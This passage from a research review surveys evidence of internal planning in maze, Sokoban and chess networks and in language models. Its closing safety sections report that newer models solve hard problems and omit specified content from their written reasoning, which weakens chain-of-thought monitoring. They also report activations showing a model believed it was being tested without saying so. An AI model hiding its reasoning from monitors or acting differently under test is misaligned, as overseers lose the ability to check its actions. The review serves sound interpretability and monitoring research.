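*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further and calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, with path strength as its learned value function. This claim is more doubtful, because the comparison between plans works like a race to the target. In one test, the team started the network with two partly built plans, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer plan. When the longer plan had three squares left to fill and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. A short path normally connects first,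 so the agent usually takes short routes without representing their length. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether path strength counts as one.

### A maze agent with a movable goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides clearer evidence about goals, from a different network. This network has 15 convolutional layers and was trained with rewards to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes walks to that corner instead, similar to the agent in the red-door example that has learned the wrong goal.

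About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the cheese's position. In 200 mazes, the team replaced these channels' values with those from another maze and checked the agent's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. That move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place.

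Changing just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer could send the agent to a new location, but the agent was harder to direct to squares far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit to the activations, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

The cheese is part of the input, like an exit given in the prompt, so the agent's learned preference for the corner is a better test of whether it has a goal of its own. Adding a certain vector to the activations made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. The study doesn't show how the agent finds a route to either place, so it is evidence that the agent represents a goal, but not evidence of search.

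### Recurrent networks that fill in dead ends

Recurrent maze solvers show that a network can benefit greatly from reusing its weights without comparing routes. DT-Net belongs to a family of such networks, and its answers closely match those of dead-end filling. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) reports that one of them, trained on 9×9-pixel images with 30 repetitions, solved an 801×801 maze when it ran for 10,000 repetitions. Dead-end filling suits this design because it applies the same rule to every cell, and each cell only needs information from its neighbours.

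These networks can also recover when their internal state is replaced with one from a different maze. The researchers made this swap after 50 repetitions, and networks that received the maze image again at every repetition still reached nearly perfect accuracy. A researcher who looked only at the final answer might therefore conclude that patching the state had no effect.

A second network, described in *NeuralSolver* (2024), seems to use a similar method. Its internal state settles first at the dead ends and then closer and closer to the correct route. This evidence comes from pictures of the changing state, not from interventions.

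However, checking whether the network's state has settled is not a reliable way to tell whether it has finished. Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net for more than 3,000 repetitions and found that its state usually kept alternating between two points, even though its answers were correct.

### What may depend on recurrence or on a grid

| Finding | Does it need recurrence? | Does it need a grid-shaped network? |
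|---|---|---|
| Stored plans that affect behaviour | Apparently not | Unclear |
| Better play after waiting | Yes, to carry work over between steps | Possibly |
| Paths that grow square by square | Reusing weights makes this easier | Probably, in this form |
| Use on much larger boards | Helps, by allowing more repetitions | Largely, since the same kernels fit any board size |
| A goal moved by editing one activation | No | Probably, since each activation matches a place in the maze |

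The first row is based on evidence of Sokoban plans that both Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues found in a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with no memory between moves. Storing plans on squares isn't limited to convolutional networks, since Leela's transformer does something similar. But attention can connect distant squares in one layer, so a transformer has less need to extend a path one square at a time.

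*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) compared recurrent convolutional networks, which reuse their layers, with non-recurrent ones that had the same number of layers of computation. The recurrent networks always did better on mazes larger than those in training.

Recurrence alone did not make an agent good at Sokoban. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with a flat list of numbers, the agent solved 74% of new levels, compared with 96% for a ResNet. Agents with this flat memory also did not improve with extra time. Repeating layers within a move mattered less. A version with nine separate layers, which still carried its grids over from one move to the next, learned more slowly at first but ended up solving 94% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

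## Whether the findings apply to general language models

The Sokoban agent stores its plans on a grid and reuses the same weights at every tick. An ordinary language model does neither, and is trained mostly to predict text. To learn about language models from small planning networks, we have to assume that a network trained on one task and a network trained on all kinds of text compute in similar ways. There is now good evidence that language models sometimes plan ahead internally, but much less that they use the methods found in networks trained on mazes, graphs or chess.

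### Why the inference could fail

Researchers choose these tasks because they favour search, so finding search in a network trained on mazes would reveal little about how often training produces it elsewhere. Even on these tasks, most of the transformers studied look ahead without clearly comparing alternatives. Language model training favours search less strongly, so language models might search even less, although they also have far more capacity.

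The training data are also unusually clean. In the balanced graphs, long look-ahead is as common as short, whereas ordinary text is probably closer to the naive graphs, where almost every example is easy. But text also contains easy and hard versions of the same problem, and Frydenlund's star-graph experiments suggest that such a mixture helps a network build up to long chains. We can't determine from experiments on artificial data whether this benefit outweighs the shortage of hard examples in text.

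Large networks may also solve a problem differently from small ones. Even Stan and Terry, two maze models of similar size and accuracy, stored connections in different ways. A language model has room for many specialised rules, and it can write out its reasoning instead of fitting a long search into one forward pass.

Training transformers on planning tasks can be useful even if it doesn't show how language models work. This work has shown that a transformer can learn to look several steps ahead in a single forward pass. It also suggests where to look for search in language models. The tree model, for example, stored partial paths at commas and other tokens that held no other information needed for the task. Researchers can also test their tools on problems where they know the right answer. Jenner found that existing techniques were enough to detect look-ahead in Leela, and thinks that using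 a weaker model to select interesting inputs could help well beyond chess. Researchers still have to test each resulting hypothesis on a language model.

### Planned words in language models

The best-known example of hidden planning comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which Hanna and Ameisen describe. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers found a feature for "rabbit", and intervening on features like it changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. This reaches grade 3 of the earlier standard, because a representation of a later word affects the present choice. The experiment doesn't establish that the model evaluates several possible rhymes and selects one.

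Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". All five models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, but only the largest passed 80% for "an". The two smallest always chose "a".

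The smaller models could sometimes work out the later word but still get an earlier one wrong. In a similar task, they could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made the model worse at choosing "an" but had almost no effect when the answer was "a". The plan seems to matter mainly when it must override the model's default choice. Jenner and colleagues likewise got clearer results in chess after they removed the puzzles that a weaker network could solve.

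This is planning over a very short distance, and the Qwen models did much less of it in poetry. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines of couplets. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, but usually with little planning. It began the second line, detected that the end was near, and then retrieved the sound it needed from the first line.

To test whether the rhyme shaped the rest of the second line, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then ended on the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so these features help control the ending. The earlier words in the second line often changed too, but the changes did not prepare for the new rhyme. Under the same intervention, a model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original wording as from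 the altered wording.

In a minority of couplets, the larger models had a feature for a specific upcoming word and seemed to use it to set up a short phrase, such as "in the night". Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyme involved planning further ahead. The difference could come from scale or training, but the two studies don't separate them.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to find where models store information about what they will write. In three model families, information that could support a plan was easier to read at the newline token in larger models. But only some models developed what the paper calls a planning site, and strong probe results did not guarantee one. A successful probe in a large language model is therefore no better evidence of planning than one in a maze model.

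Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan piecemeal, one kind of task at a time. A model may learn to plan ahead when choosing "an", because the pattern is common and planning improves its predictions, yet never learn to plan a couplet. This is a problem for anyone hoping to find a single search procedure in a language model and identify its goal. It also means that failing to find planning in one task is only weak evidence about whether the model plans in others.

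The researchers suggest that teacher forcing may give models little reason to plan during ordinary training. If a model wrongly predicts "a", training supplies the correct "an", so the model never has to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could give it more reason to plan. The largest model whose internals the researchers examined has 14 billion parameters, so their results probably understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

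### The same planning task in small and large models

Xu and colleagues made the most direct comparison by giving the same star graphs to a small transformer and to general language models. Each model had to name the first node on the arm that leads to the goal, without writing anything beforehand. For an arm of *m* steps, the model must trace *m* − 1 edges back from the goal or do something equivalent.

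Each training or fine-tuning run used arms of only one length, so the model couldn't learn from shorter problems first. The table shows the longest arms on which each model did detectably better than guessing.

| Model | Parameters | How it learned the task | Longest arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 1.6 million | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | Fine-tuned | 3 steps |
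| Qwen 3-32B | 32 billion | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | Not public | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Not public | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

This measure is lenient because a model passes at a given length if it beats guessing for any one number of arms, even if it often chooses wrongly.

The much larger language models shared the small transformer's difficulty with long arms, but not its difficulty with many arms. Both the small transformer and the language models first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which gives the same score as guessing among the arms. They then either found a method for tracing the whole arm or memorized the training graphs. But with ten arms, the small transformer failed even to learn which nodes were next to the start, while Qwen 2.5-7B solved three-step graphs perfectly.

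The fine-tuned models' five-step limit comes largely from how they learned. Direct training on six, seven or eight steps never got them above chance, but models trained on five steps could handle up to eight at test time, so they could carry out the method over longer distances than they could discover it. When Xu and colleagues trained the models to write out the path from the goal, the models solved 20-step arms after 20 training updates. Small transformers trained on a mixture of distances have gone much further in a single pass. The figures in the table are therefore not fixed limits on what a language model can compute internally.

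### Language models on mazes

In the grid-maze experiments by Li and colleagues, language models relied heavily on written reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost no 5×5 mazes when asked directly for a path, even with a list of connections. When told to reason step by step first, it solved 78%.

Li and colleagues then asked four questions about distances in the same maze, with the last question repeating the first. The models mostly treated the repeated question as a new one. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that the models don't build a lasting map of the maze. But a model could have a map and still recompute the answer.

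The scoring may also have made the models look worse at finding routes. A path had to match the stored solution exactly, but the generator added loops, which can create several equally short routes. Each size had only 50 mazes, so small differences between models mean little.

Li and colleagues tested only the models' written output. They did not look for the connection features that Spies and colleagues found in Stan and Terry, or for attention heads that follow open passages. A language model that fails at mazes might still represent the maze accurately but be unable to use that representation to plan. One that succeeds might do nearly all of its planning in the text it writes.

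### Have researchers found the same mechanisms?

None of these studies locates a mechanism from the tree, maze or chess networks inside a general language model. Xu and colleagues come closest. The attention patterns described earlier suggest that their small transformer traced the correct arm back from the goal when there were three or more arms. They inferred from the language models' wrong answers that those models used a similar method.

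In 95% of its errors, Qwen 2.5-7B named a node further along the correct arm. A model would make this kind of mistake if it traced the path back from the goal but stopped too early. Such mistakes made up a smaller share of more capable models' errors, which Xu and colleagues think could mean that those models learn several strategies at once. If so, an explanation taken from the small transformer would cover less of what models do as they get larger.

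The weights of the Qwen models are public, so researchers could test directly whether a model fine-tuned on star graphs traces the path back from the goal. They could replace the model's information about a node in the middle of the correct arm with information about a node on another arm. If the model does trace the path back, it should then choose the other arm. Brinkmann and colleagues' experiments on trees show how to make such a test specific to one step of the path.

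Planned rhymes resemble look-ahead in chess because in both, information about a later choice affects an earlier one. But Leela stores a future move at the square where the piece will land, and a poem has no equivalent place for a word that the model hasn't written. Nobody has shown that the two networks do this with the same arrangement of heads and features, and there is no evidence here of a language model choosing between competing whole plans as the Sokoban agent does.

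### How useful this work is for AI safety

Jenner considers the chess work only mildly useful for safety, partly because Leela probably has no explicit goal that researchers could find and replace. Jenner also doubts that a vague account of how a network works would help much, and thinks simpler methods such as probing may be enough to find the parts of a network that matter for safety.

The project also taught the team less about Leela than Jenner had hoped. It was fairly easy to find evidence of look-ahead without understanding the algorithm that produces it. That is encouraging for anyone who only wants to detect planning in a language model, but detecting a plan may not reveal how the model selected it or what would make the model select another.

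Since then, hidden computation has become a more pressing concern. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties this approach relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

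One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take them about six. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

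Xu and colleagues argued that limits on hidden planning support monitoring a model's written reasoning, because a model that can't plan internally has to write its plan down. The AISI result weakens that argument for newer models, so people can no longer assume that difficult reasoning will appear in the text. The result doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra searches internally. It also doesn't refute the star-graph findings, since a hard mathematics problem may need a lot of knowledge and parallel calculation but few steps in sequence.

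The trend may continue. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing out their reasoning. Some changes to the architecture also improved this ability.

This makes understanding hidden computation more valuable, but leading research teams are giving less priority to working out complete algorithms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining a network's mechanisms. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read a model's activations. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude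 models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of the newer tools, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

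Training doesn't directly reward the tool for true descriptions, so researchers need cases where they can check them, and planning tasks could supply some. Both parts of the tool start as copies of the model under study, so the tool wouldn't work on a maze transformer that can't write English. But researchers could fine-tune a language model on star graphs, use patching to establish which arm it traces, and see whether the description names the right nodes. This would test the safety tool without assuming that language models plan the way maze networks do.

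Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers have exaggerated how tangled large networks are. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, which considered each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% had one main role and only about 2–4% remained unexplained. If these figures hold up, it should be easier to look for a known planning mechanism in a large model. Labels for individual neurons would still leave much to explain. Researchers can edit single connections in Stan and Terry's maps, but they still don't know how either model chooses a branch at a fork.
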